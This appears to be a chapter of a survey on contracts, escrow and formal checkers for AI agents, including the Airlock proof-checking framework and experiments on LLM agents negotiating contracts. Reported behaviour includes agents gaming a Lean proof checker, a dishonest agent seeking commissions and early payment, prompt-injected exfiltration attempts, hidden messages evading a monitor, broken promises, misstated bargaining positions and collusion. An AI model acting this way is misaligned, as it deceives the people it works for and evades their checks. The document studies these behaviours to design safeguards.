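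Although two companies announced the deal, both negotiating agents were ClawBank's, and Shodai supplied the software. *ClawBank and Shodai Ship the First Ricardian Contract Signed Between Agents*, an enthusiastic article about the launch, adds that both agents were incorporated in Ohio. If the account is accurate, agents can now complete the paperwork of a small sale. The deal is only weak evidence about enforcement, because the same company had both agents and neither had an obvious reason to cheat. Neither article gives the price or any independent confirmation that the payment went through.

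### Whom the parties now depend on

The table applies the earlier test of dependence to the $400 job with a $40 deposit. The agents can use either an escrow company or a smart contract, but both options need an oracle.

| | Exposure | Who can change the terms | Cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow company | Retailer: $400. Translation company: $40, rising to $440 once it has delivered | The company, if it can alter its own rules | Nothing before the deposit; afterwards, both sides need its cooperation |
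| Oracle | Retailer: $360 to $400 if bad files pass. Translation company: up to $440 if good files fail | Whoever runs or updates the test | Both sides must agree on a replacement, if one exists |
| Blockchain and contract code | Same sums as with the escrow company | Anyone with the power to update the contract, or the network's operators acting together | No early exit unless the code contains one |

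Sharma acknowledges that nothing in PACT stops the escrow holder from keeping the money. The signed records would show who took it, but any consequence would have to come from the holder's reputation or a court. Several holders who must act together would be harder to corrupt, though they could disagree and leave the money stuck.

A smart contract without an update key removes the single holder but makes mistakes permanent. Both sides still depend on the oracle. Before the deal, the retailer may have many blockchains and escrow services to choose from, but only one or two verifiers that can competently judge Portuguese product descriptions at an acceptable price. In Emerson's terms, the verifier then has more power over both sides than whoever holds the money.

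The parties have to plan for withdrawal before anyone pays into escrow. The retailer can withdraw by Wednesday evening for $50 only if someone has coded that right into the smart contract. The escrow protects only one order at a time, so it doesn't limit the price the translation company can ask at renewal.

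## Can a checker block every action that would break a contract?

If the translation agent sends the retailer's unreleased catalogue to a competitor, escrow can return the retailer's $400, but no refund or penalty can undo the leak. The *Proof-Carrying Contracts* framework of Ciliberto and colleagues is meant to prevent such leaks by requiring an agent to prove that each action keeps to the contract. A program called the Airlock checks each proof and carries out the action only if the proof is valid.

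In the running example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The family cannot inspect the agency's agent, which may prefer hotels that pay the agency a commission.

### What the two sides sign

The travel contract has three clauses, which must hold at every moment, and a goal, which triggers payment.

| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Budget clause | The agent commits at most 2,000 euros, including fees |
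| Passport clause | The passport goes only to the designated consulate |
| Hotel clause | Every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10 |
| Goal | Confirmed bookings for all three nights and a granted visa |
| Payment | The agency gets 300 euros from escrow once its agent proves the goal |
| Refund | The family gets the 300 euros back if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass |

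The 300 euros are separate from the travel budget. In symbols, the clauses are

spent ≤ 2000, disclosed ⊆ {consulate}, and rating(h) ≥ 7 for every booked hotel h

No formula can determine whether a hotel suits a family, so the two sides agree on an "expert" whose verdict counts as the truth. Here the expert is a language model that uses a fixed prompt to rate hotels from photos and reviews. The Airlock records each rating and returns the same one if the agent asks again with the same evidence.

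The agent has five tools for rating a hotel, booking one, downloading mail, sending the passport and claiming payment. Each tool has a model that describes every state the records might pass through while the tool runs. A simple model of booking a room for up to 900 euros would allow two outcomes. Either the booking fails and the records stay as they were, or the records gain a booking and the committed total rises by 900. A model must include every outcome that can occur, though it may also include some that never do.

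The agency's agent runs inside the Airlock, a sandbox that limits what the agent can reach. The agent can act on the outside world only through the five tools. The Airlock also holds the passport and the escrow. Both sides can use remote attestation to check which software the Airlock runs, so they do not have to trust whoever hosts it.

### From a request to an action

Each action follows the same steps:

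1. The Airlock shows the agent the current records and messages, but hides the contents of the passport.
2. The agent picks a tool and an input, and writes a proof.
3. The Airlock works out the statement that the proof has to establish, called the obligation.
4. A small checking program tests the proof against that statement.
5. If the proof is valid, the Airlock runs the tool. If not, nothing runs, and the agent gets the reason as an error message and can try something else.

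The obligation for a call has two parts. They must hold in every state that satisfies the clauses and fits what the agent can see:

- the tool's model allows at least one outcome, and
- every outcome the model allows satisfies the clauses.

The agent has to cover every state that fits what it sees because it may not know which one is real. Without the first part, a call that the model doesn't cover would pass, since "every outcome is safe" is trivially true when there are no outcomes. The payment tool relies on the first part. Its model allows no outcome unless the goal holds, so the only way to meet its obligation is to prove the goal.

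While the agent is writing its proof, the world can change, and the Airlock repeatedly runs a control routine that either waits or ends the contract, for instance when the deadline is close. The agent sets a maximum number of rounds of this routine for its request, and it must prove that the call would be safe after any number of rounds up to that maximum. If the proof takes longer, the request lapses.

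The Airlock has to write the obligation itself, because an agent that wrote its own could choose something easier to prove. Ciliberto and colleagues report that agents have cheated this way in a system for submitting Lean proofs, by changing the notation so that a hard statement became trivial.

### A session with a dishonest agent

In the paper's sample session, the agency's agent first tries to book Hotel Belvedere for 260 euros, because Belvedere pays the agency a commission. The price is well within the budget, but the records contain no rating for Belvedere. The statement to prove is therefore false, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock rejects the call. The agent then has Belvedere rated and gets a 5. It asks again and gets the same 5.

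Next it tries Hotel Aurora, which is rated 8, and asks to book it for the first night for 900 euros. Under the simple model above, the proof has two cases. If the booking fails, the records don't change, so the clauses still hold. If it succeeds, the clauses also hold, because the committed total rises from 0 to 900, which is below 2,000, the hotel's rating is at least 7, and the passport hasn't been sent anywhere. The Airlock therefore accepts the proof and books the room.

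An email supposedly from the visa office then tells the agent to send the passport to another address. The agent tries, and the Airlock rejects the call because the address is not the consulate's. The Airlock does not need to detect that the email is a trick, just as it did not need information about Belvedere's commission.

Finally, the agent claims its payment while the visa is still pending. The goal does not hold yet, so the Airlock rejects the claim. Once the agent has booked all three nights and the consulate has granted the visa, the agent can prove that the goal holds, and the Airlock releases the 300 euros. The family does not have to approve the payment.

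### Why checking is easier than finding

Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 10,403 takes some searching, but anyone can quickly confirm that 101 × 103 = 10,403. Proofs are also easier to check than to find. An agent may have to try many approaches and invent intermediate results to find a proof, but a program checking it only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule.

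This lets the Airlock leave the difficult work of writing the proof to an untrusted party. The agent can write the proof itself, use Lean's automatic tools or ask a specialised prover, and the checker treats all proofs alike. Anyone who doubts the checker can run several independent ones and require all of them to accept. If their results are combined correctly, one sound checker is enough to stop an invalid proof.

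The idea comes from proof-carrying code, which George Necula described in 1997. A program comes with a proof that it is safe, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. Ciliberto and colleagues instead ask for a proof for each action, so the agent doesn't have to plan the whole trip in advance or explain how it makes its choices.

A fixed rule would be simpler, but it can be too strict. For example, a limit of 600 euros a night keeps a three-night stay within 2,000 euros, but it also forbids one night at 900 euros and two at 500 each, which total only 1,900. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that no safe rule using the same models and the same view of the records can allow a call that fails their obligation, so no safe check with those inputs can be more permissive than theirs.

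Proofs add little to the travel contract, however. A rule that adds each price to a running total would also accept 900, 500 and 500, and a few lines of code could check the passport and hotel clauses. Proofs become useful when a clause is so complex that no program can decide every case, because the checker can still verify any proof the agent finds. But an agent that can't find a proof in time can't act, even if the action is safe.

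### What the theorems promise

Under the central theorem, the clauses hold at every instant from the contract's start until it closes, even in the middle of a call, whatever requests and proofs the agent submits. Under another, the contract ends in at most one of three ways: it never starts because the conditions for starting are missing, it pays out with the goal met, or it terminates for an agreed reason. If it has a deadline, payment or termination begins by then. Ciliberto and colleagues have written their theory in Lean, with machine-checked proofs.

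The guarantees depend on seven assumptions, none of which concerns the agent's honesty or competence. The table gives an invented example of how each assumption could fail in the travel contract.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The checker accepts only true statements | A bug lets a false proof through |
| The models cover every change to the records that can occur while a tool runs | A retry books a room twice, but the model allows for only one booking |
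| The contract starts with its clauses satisfied, and the control routine keeps them satisfied | The routine waits too long to begin the refund by day 30 |
| The Airlock runs exactly as specified | Someone changes the price from 900 to 1,900 euros after the check |
| The records stay true of the world | A hotel charges more than the recorded maximum |
| If the records satisfy the clauses, the world has the protection the parties specified | The budget clause counts only receipts, so charges without receipts go over 2,000 euros |
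| The agent can affect the trip only through the Airlock | The agent also has a login to the family's payment account |

Extending the models to cover whatever the agent might do on its own would not remove the need for the last assumption. If the agent could overspend directly at any time, every model would have to include overspending as a possible outcome. No call would be provably safe, and the Airlock would have to reject them all.

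The same assumption matters for privacy. An agent usually sends what it reads to the company that runs its language model, so that company can see it even if the Airlock checks every tool call. The company can't see the passport's contents, because they never reach the agent, but it can see the family's messages unless the model runs on protected hardware. Without that hardware, the family has to accept the company as a recipient.

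### From correct records to a safe trip

The checker works only from records, so it protects the family only as far as those records match what happens. Ciliberto and colleagues use a payment ledger to show how to make the two match.

Suppose the agent books a room for up to 900 euros. The booking tool first writes 900 euros in the ledger and only then sends the payment provider an instruction with a limit of 900. If it waited for the receipt before writing anything down, the provider could charge the account while the ledger still showed the money as available, and the agent could commit it a second time. With the right order, every instruction satisfies

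amount charged ≤ limit issued ≤ amount recorded

Across all instructions, the total charged is at most the total recorded, which the budget clause caps at 2,000 euros. This also holds for charges that arrive after the contract has closed, provided nobody can issue new instructions.

The two inequalities depend on different parties. Programmers can verify that the tool records the amount before it sends the instruction, but only the payment provider can ensure that charges stay within the limit. If the provider tolerates overcharges of 5%, the tool has to record 945 euros instead of 900.

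Hotel bookings are harder because the hotel can change its mind. After a cancellation, it is still true that the hotel confirmed the room, but no longer true that it is holding the room. A digital signature shows that the confirmation came from the hotel, but not that the hotel will honour it. If the family wants to pay the agency only for rooms the hotel is still holding, the hotel must commit to holding them until a stated date, and the agent must prove its goal before that date. Even then, the guarantee covers only the moment when payment begins, so the hotel could still cancel a week later, after the agency has been paid.

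The family therefore no longer has to trust the agency's agent, but it depends on the Airlock's software, the payment provider, the hotels and the expert. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that, before signing, the two sides list every remaining assumption, the evidence for it, who is responsible for it and what happens if it proves false. They mention deposits and insurance as possible remedies but do not design any.

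### Clauses that miss the point

Even perfect records and tools can't prevent a bad result if the contract specifies the wrong thing. Ciliberto and colleagues imagine a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and destinations to match. The agent could book a flight to Rome on 3 May and a hotel in Naples from 10 May. The Airlock would accept both bookings because each satisfies the clauses, even though the family couldn't use them together.

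The travel contract has a similar gap. Its goal requires a hotel for each of the three nights but doesn't say where, so three hotels in three countries would satisfy it. An agent that looks for the most profitable plan the clauses allow might book them, though a sensible agent would not.

The theorems don't cover this gap. A proof can establish that the clauses imply a stated protection, such as "total charges never exceed 2,000 euros", but people have to decide whether that is the protection they want. Ciliberto and colleagues propose "formalizer" agents that would turn a family's wishes into clauses, explain the clauses in ordinary language and look for unwelcome outcomes that they permit. Such an agent could show the family the flight to Rome and the hotel in Naples before anyone signs. It is untested whether it would find the gaps that matter.

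The expert has the same weakness. A hotel could write its description to get a high rating from the language model that evaluates it, and the Airlock would record that rating as the truth. The two sides can test the model on misleading descriptions beforehand and agree on which evidence it sees, but these steps only make the model harder to fool, not impossible.

A contract can also be exactly what both sides want and still harm someone else. The price-fixing truces in the vending-machine simulation collapsed because the agents could undercut one another. An Airlock could have held each agent to the clause "Never sell below $2.15", which is easy to prove. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that some contracts might need approval or disclosure before an Airlock can enforce them.

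### What a checker cannot force

An agent can break a promise by doing nothing. If the translation agent never delivers the 5,000 descriptions, it never makes a forbidden call, so the checker has nothing to block. The Airlock could refund the retailer's $400 at the deadline, as an escrow service would, but the retailer would still have no translations on Friday. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems rule out bad states but do not guarantee that the agent makes progress. The framework can therefore prevent an agent from breaking a promise not to do something, such as leaking a catalogue, but if the agent fails to do something it promised, the framework can control only who gets the money.

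The agent can also get stuck through actions that the Airlock accepted. Suppose it books two nights at 900 euros each. Both bookings are within the budget, but only 200 euros remain for the third night. If no hotel with a rating of 7 costs that little, the agent cannot meet the goal. After 30 days the family gets its 300 euros back, but it has committed 1,800 euros to an incomplete trip. A refused visa would have much the same effect, because the contract gives the agent no tool for cancelling rooms. The family could avoid this by requiring free cancellation or a visa before the first booking, if it thinks of either in advance.

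*Proof-Carrying Contracts* covers one agent under one contract. Ciliberto and colleagues leave two cases for a second paper: several agents sharing resources, and chains of subcontracts. Agents in a market would usually face both.

They also have not tested the framework in practice, though its mathematics has been checked. They have not measured how often agents find the proofs they need, how long this takes, what it costs, or how often a formal contract matches what people meant. They recommend that any future test should report completed tasks and rejected calls as well as violations, because a system that rejects every call would have no violations.

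### Checkers that need no proofs

Other systems from 2026 enforce simpler contracts without asking the agent for proofs. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) tests each action against a set of rules. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) limits how much an agent may consume and for how long. Bhardwaj's Agent Behavioral Contracts framework, which *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) builds on, allows for mistakes and specifies how reliably agents must comply.

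| System | What it guarantees | Against whom |
|---|---|---|
| Ciliberto and colleagues | The clauses hold throughout, if the models and records match the world | Any agent, even a hostile one, that can act only through the Airlock |
| David and colleagues | Every action that takes place obeys the rules | Any agent, even a hijacked one, if all its actions pass through the monitor |
| Ye and Tan | The agent stops once it has used up its budget or time | Agents that run on by mistake or waste resources |
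| Bhardwaj's framework | The agent complies at a stated rate | Agents that make occasional errors |

David and colleagues use the example of a security firm whose agent looks for weaknesses in a client's websites. The agent may only read pages on the client's domain, may send at most 10,000 requests and may report only to the firm's dashboard. A program called a monitor tests every action before it happens:

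- The target is in scope.
- The contract allows this kind of action.
- The contract does not explicitly forbid it.
- The remaining budget covers it.
- Any declared information goes to an approved recipient.

In one scenario, a page contains a hidden instruction telling the agent to send all its findings to an outside address. The monitor blocks the agent's request because the address is out of scope, regardless of what prompted the request. The main theorem, which David and colleagues checked in Lean, is that the actions the monitor lets through always satisfy the contract, even if the agent is hostile. The theorem assumes that no action can bypass the monitor and that the monitor receives a correct description of each one.

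These tests are quick, but they check only the action, not its consequences. To be sure that the permitted requests can't crash the client's website, the firm has to show that separately. Ciliberto and colleagues would instead make "the website stays up" a clause and require a proof that each request satisfies it. Such proofs would be possible only with a good model of how the website responds.

The monitor also doesn't read the contents of the agent's requests. The basic version detects which site a request goes to but not which page. A hijacked agent could therefore put a secret in the address of a page on the client's own site, and an attacker who controls that site could read it. David and colleagues exclude such hidden messages from their guarantee, along with signals sent through the timing of requests.

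Another proven limit concerns new tools. No program can decide, for every possible tool, whether that tool will ever attempt a forbidden action. A program that could do this could also solve the halting problem, which asks whether an arbitrary program ever stops, and no program can solve that in general. A firm can still let its agent pick up new tools safely, but only by confining each tool so that the monitor can observe what it does.

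### Budgets and error rates

Ye and Tan start from an incident in late 2025 in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. Nobody had set a spending limit. In their framework, a contract states what the agent receives and must produce, which tools it may use, its resource budget, how long it may run, what counts as success and what ends the contract early. The budget might allow 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that model providers charge for), 50 calls to outside services and $5 in other costs.

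The contract ends automatically when the agent reaches a limit, for two reasons. In research that Ye and Tan cite, language models often exceeded tight budgets stated in their instructions. Penalties also don't suit agents that exist for only one task.

This stops the next call but not the one already under way. If an agent has used 95,000 of its 100,000 tokens and its next call uses 20,000, it ends at 115,000. Ciliberto and colleagues contrast this with their own framework, where the clauses must hold both during and between calls.

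When an agent delegates work, its helpers' total consumption must not exceed the original budget. Ye and Tan suggest keeping 10% to 15% in reserve, so an agent with 100,000 tokens might keep 10,000 and give three helpers 30,000 each. In their experiments, contracts reduced token use by 90% in tasks with repeated rounds of work, and no group of agents exceeded its shared budget. These results concern waste, and a translation agent that stays within its token budget can still leak the catalogue.

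Someone outside can also cancel one of these contracts at any time, even when the agent has nearly finished. The travel contract gives the family no such right. A right to cancel is reasonable for Ye and Tan, whose contracts mainly protect whoever pays for the agent's resources, but an agency that had nearly finished its work would not want to give it to a client.

Bhardwaj's framework distinguishes hard rules from soft ones, includes procedures for recovering from a violation, and does not require perfect compliance. As *AgentAssay* (2026) restates the standard, an agent's compliance rate must exceed a set minimum over a run of consecutive observations, while its measured behavioural drift stays below a limit.

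Whether a compliance rate is good enough depends on how much harm a breach does. If a translation agent follows the style guide in 95% of descriptions, the retailer can correct the rest. If an agent handles a passport correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance that it makes no mistakes in 40 uses is about 13%. A rate measured in ordinary work also gives little protection against an agent that behaves well until it can gain a lot from one breach.

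Rates are also hard to combine. Suppose three agents each comply 95% of the time and a job succeeds only if all three do. The job succeeds 95% of the time if their failures always coincide, and 85% of the time if they never do. Independent failures would give about 86%, but agents that run on the same language model may well fail together. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* seeks reliability bounds that don't assume independence. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) argues more broadly that some groups of people and agents cross a threshold beyond which contracts that bind one agent at a time can no longer settle who is accountable for what the group does.

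## What happens when AI agents are given contracts in experiments?

Escrow services and checkers help only agents that can agree on sensible terms and then act on them. Researchers first studied this with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022) addresses how such programs can behave badly when what earns each one the most reward differs from what is best for the group. In the journal version, Haupt, Christoffersen, Damani and colleagues (2024) let the programs sign contracts that transfer reward between them. In theory, some of these contracts ensure that every stable outcome gives the group as much total reward as possible, though Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *CoopEval* that they may divide it very unequally.

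Those programs bargained over only one number in a contract of fixed form, according to *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026). Language models can write and negotiate the terms themselves, and both of these 2026 studies let them do so.

### Four games, with and without a mechanism

Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two settings of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They told each model to maximise its own points in four games:

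- **Prisoner's dilemma.** The payoffs are the same as in the retailer's example.
- **Public goods game.** Each of three players keeps one point or puts it into a pool. The pool grows by half, and all three share it equally.
- **Traveler's dilemma.** Two sellers each choose a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, each earns that amount. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns its own price plus 2, and the other earns that same lower price minus 2.
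- **Trust game.** An investor decides whether to entrust more money to a business owner, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

In each game, players who reason selfishly end up worse off than if they had all cooperated. The models played every game first with no mechanism and then with each of several mechanisms.

Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, partners changed every round. In one version, a player saw only its partner's recent record, and in the other it also saw the records of that partner's earlier partners.

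The third addition was a mediator, which here means a program with a published plan. Each player either moves for itself or delegates its move to the mediator. The mediator sees how many players have delegated and makes the same move for all of them. Suppose the retailer and the translation company have a mediator that cooperates if both delegate and defects if only one does. The retailer's payoffs are then:

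| | Translation agent delegates | Translation agent cooperates by itself | Translation agent defects by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer's agent delegates | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Retailer's agent cooperates by itself | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Retailer's agent defects by itself | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating never pays the retailer less than its other options, and pays more if the translation agent also delegates. The mediator achieves much the same result as CliqueBot without either side having to read or copy the other's program, but both have to trust the mediator to follow its plan.

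The fourth addition was a contract that attaches a payment to each move. A player that makes the move either receives this sum from the others or pays it to them, and the contract takes effect only if everyone signs. Suppose a player that cooperates receives 2 from the other side:

| | Other side cooperates | Other side defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Defect | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 |

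Cooperating now yields 1 more than cheating, whatever the other side does. If only one side cheats, the cheater gets 1 and the other side still gets 2, as with expectation damages in the earlier example.

The models had to design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each player proposed one, then voted for every proposal it approved of. The proposal with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. Each player then decided whether to delegate to the mediator or sign the contract.

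Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can in principle support cooperation. An outcome is stable if no player could gain by changing its own plan at any point in the game. If every player prefers some other outcome to a stable outcome of the original game, each mechanism can make that outcome stable too. Repetition and reputation also need a high enough chance of another round, and reputation needs the fuller records.

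The proof extends the threat from the repeated game to all four mechanisms. If anyone departs from the agreed plan, everyone returns to the old outcome. But the old outcome also remains stable, so the theorem can't be used to predict what a group of models will do.

### Contracts helped most, reputation least

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time, whether or not it used reasoning. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most games and about a fifth of the time in the public goods game.

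The table gives average payoffs, rescaled so that 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
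| Reputation, fuller records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Contracts did best on average, but most of their lead over mediation comes from the public goods game. In the trust game, meeting the same partner again worked better than either. Mediation also did worse because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the mediator. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was its best move but still randomised to "stay unpredictable".

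Reputation did poorly even though its records were accurate and free to read. This suggests that models may make poor use of accurate records, which would be a further obstacle beyond the fake reviews that fill the public registries of 2026. The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. Showing them more of the history made the results worse. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation under reputation also tended to rise when another round became less likely, even though players then had less future business to lose.

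One good contract was often enough for a whole group, because the other agents usually recognised and approved it. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts would have made cooperating at least as good as defecting whatever the other players did, compared with 81% in the prisoner's dilemma. The trust game was harder because its two players have different roles. Claude's proposals made cooperation stable in 83% of cases in that game, while the other models' proposals did so in 50% to 67%.

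A contract can raise the group's total but leave one party worse off than it would have been without the contract. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point each player gets when everyone defects, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78. Both scores varied widely between runs. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

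In a further simulation, a population of users moved to whichever model earned more. With repetition, mediation or contracts, average payoffs ended at 0.99 or higher. Without a mechanism, the average fell to 0.02 as users left the models that sometimes cooperated. The simulation reuses payoffs from the earlier games, so it does not show what models would do if they learned from one another or looked for new ways to exploit a contract. It also leaves out the reputation mechanism, whose results depend on the whole group of players.

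The traveler's dilemma shows why more cooperation is not always desirable. The sellers cooperate by both charging $5, so a contract that "solves" the game is a price-fixing agreement, like the truces in the vending simulation. Contracts raised the sellers' average earnings from 2.19 to 4.13, but the game has no customers, so it doesn't count what they would lose from higher prices. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could also support collusion.

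The games are simple enough to appear in textbooks, and the models may have recognised them. The researchers replaced move names such as "cooperate" with neutral labels, but Gemini 3 Flash still identified one game in its reasoning as "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma". The retailer's agent would have to work out for itself which moves count as cooperation before it could attach a payment to them.

### Trading passage across a board

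Wyse and colleagues built a game in which a good contract is harder to work out. In their benchmark, CT-Bench, two agents called Red and Blue cross a four-by-four board from one corner to the opposite one. To enter a square, an agent must give up one chip of the square's colour. Half of the squares between start and finish are red and half are blue. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips for the green corner squares.

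An agent that finishes gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and one that does not finish gets nothing. The shortest route takes six moves, so an agent that uses its own chips for all six ends with 10 chips and 70 points. Together, the two agents can earn at most 140 points.

The boards differ in who needs whom:

- **Independent boards (20).** Both agents can finish with their own chips.
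- **Mutually dependent boards (20).** Neither can finish alone, and each needs exactly two chips from the other.
- **Asymmetric boards (40).** Red can finish alone, but Blue needs at least one red chip.

In the main version of the game, agents cannot simply swap chips. Instead, they exchange promises to pay for some of each other's later moves. When one agent reaches a square covered by a promise, the other decides whether to pay. This recreates the retailer's problem of having to pay first.

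Before the first move, the agents could also negotiate a contract in up to eight messages. The researchers tried three types:

- **Coded tile contract.** The agents agree who will pay for which squares. A separate language model, the judge, turns their agreement into structured data, and both agents confirm it. The game then transfers each chip automatically. An agent that has run out of the promised chips loses its whole score.
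- **Natural-language tile contract.** The agents negotiate in the same way, but nobody converts the result into data. Before each move, the judge reads the whole conversation and decides whether the agreement covers that square.
- **Coded points contract.** Each agent promises the other between 0 and 20 points if it reaches its own goal. The game transfers the points at the end.

The six models were GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-30B. In most games, each played against a copy of itself. The researchers told the agents to be selfish and gave them the best route for each side, so the results are weak evidence of how well the models find routes. Like the models in *CoopEval*, these six date from 2024 or 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 might write better contracts or find better ways around bad ones.

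### What a coded contract changed

Without a contract, the agents broke 32% of their promises on average, ranging from 1% for Haiku to 94% for Qwen3-30B. In the table, a joint score of 1 means the two agents earned all 140 points.

| Model | Promises broken without a contract | Joint score without a contract | Joint score with a coded tile contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 0.91 | 0.93 |
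| Llama 4 Maverick | 13% | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 53% | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-30B | 94% | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| Reported mean | 32% | 0.77 | 0.89 |

(The simple average of the six rates of broken promises is 37%. The reported mean presumably gives the models different weights because some made more promises than others.)

GPT-4.1 and the two Qwen models account for nearly all of the rise from 0.77 to 0.89. The other three models' scores barely changed. Haiku and Maverick were already close to the maximum, but Scout broke half its promises and still gained nothing from the contract.

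The contracts did not make the agents more honest. Agents with a coded tile contract made 38% fewer informal promises, but they still broke 29% of those they made. The improvement came from having the game carry out some exchanges itself. It moved the chips under a coded contract, so no agent could choose to breach one. The experiment therefore tests whether models can draft and use contracts that someone else enforces perfectly. It does not address who would enforce them in a real market.

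A second version of the game supports this explanation. The agents swap chips on the spot, so neither has to rely on a promise about a later move. In this version, the coded tile contract raised the average joint score only from 0.81 to 0.84.

How the contract was written made a large difference on the mutually dependent boards. Both agents finished in 79% of games with a coded tile contract and 61% with no contract, but only 46% with a natural-language contract.

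The judge does not seem to be the main cause. It wrongly approved only three of 1,155 moves, each time by confusing a square with a nearby one, though this count excludes moves it wrongly refused. The two types of contract also covered about the same number of squares, around 1.3 per agent. Each agent needed two chips from the other, so the agents had to arrange the rest informally.

Agents traded less beyond the contract when it was written in natural language. They proposed 1.4 further exchanges per game, compared with 3.0 under coded contracts, and accepted 0.7 instead of 1.4. When they declined to trade, they cited the existing contract as the reason in 94% of cases with a natural-language contract and 74% with a coded one. They apparently assumed that a vague contract covered more than it did. The structured list of squares in a coded contract may have made the gaps easier to see.

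This result is less certain than the others. Most models played each board only once with each type of contract. When Wyse and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 five times per board, the share of its games in which both agents finished changed by 10 percentage points for natural-language contracts and by about 3 or less for coded ones. The ranking of the contract types stayed the same.

### Bargaining with a weaker partner

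On the asymmetric boards, Blue depends on Red but Red does not depend on Blue. Emerson's theory predicts that Red will get the better terms. With coded tile contracts, however, Blue's average score rose by 68% compared with no contract, while Red's did not change significantly. In 49% of these contracts, the two agents agreed to pay for the same number of squares.

Red could have asked for more than an even exchange. Suppose Red can finish alone in six moves, for 70 points, and Blue needs one red chip to do the same. If Red supplies the chip for one of Blue's moves and Blue supplies the chips for two of Red's, Red ends with 75 points and Blue with 65. But Red's own route contains no blue squares, so Red must first find another route of the same length where it could use Blue's chips. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models missed such opportunities and settled for an even exchange. Both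 agents earned more than they could have alone in only 6% of these games, and in none without a contract.

Points contracts are easier to bargain over, since an agent can ask for more without planning a new route. Their terms were also much more one-sided. On 39% of the asymmetric boards, the contract promised points to only one agent, and for the two Qwen models the figure was 74%. In one negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, Red asked for all 20 of Blue's finishing points in return for one red chip. Blue offered 5, and they settled on 18, with Red giving Blue no points in return.

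Those terms could still benefit both. If each agent then finished in six moves, Red would end with 83 points instead of 70, and Blue with 57 instead of nothing. The contract gave Red points if Blue finished, but it did not oblige Red to hand over the chip. The agents still had to arrange that by an ordinary promise. Two copies of GPT-4.1 signed a points contract in every game, but on the asymmetric boards they never both did better than they could have alone. Across all models and boards, points contracts left the joint score almost unchanged, at 0.78.

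Red's advantage also depended on what it could see. Red negotiated an average net gain of 12.9 points on the asymmetric boards when GPT-4.1 could see the other side's position, chips and best route, compared with 5.1 when neither side could see this information. A retailer whose agent reveals that it has no other translator may therefore get worse terms, even if the contract is perfectly enforceable.

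An agent can also bargain by misstating its alternatives. On one mutually dependent board, a copy of GPT-4.1 playing Blue insisted that it could finish without help and demanded a green chip as an extra payment. The claim was false, and Blue's partner had the information to see this, but it accepted the claim and agreed to give Blue the chip. It is unclear from the transcript whether Blue was bluffing or had misread the board.

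### When the partners are different models

Most of these games paired a model with itself, which makes it hard to tell what happens when a reliable agent meets an unreliable one. So Wyse and colleagues ran 320 more games on the mutually dependent boards, pairing GPT-4.1 with either Qwen3-30B or Haiku. The table gives the average scores, with the agent that moved first listed first.

| Pair | Without a contract | With a coded tile contract |
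|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-30B | 0.0 and 8.0 | 54.0 and 47.2 |
| Qwen3-30B and GPT-4.1 | 51.5 and 3.2 | 65.2 and 48.5 |
| GPT-4.1 and Haiku 4.5 | 69.5 and 60.5 | 60.0 and 60.0 |
| Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 | 63.0 and 70.5 | 60.8 and 59.0 |

When Qwen3-30B moved first without a contract, it used GPT-4.1's chips to reach the goal and then stopped cooperating. It kept 6 of its 102 promises, while GPT-4.1 kept 34 of 43. The coded contract protected GPT-4.1 and also raised Qwen3-30B's score, because the two could make exchanges that had previously failed.

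A points contract did not provide this protection. When Qwen3-30B moved first, GPT-4.1 averaged only 3.9 points with this type of contract, because the agents still had to rely on each other's promises to pay for individual moves.

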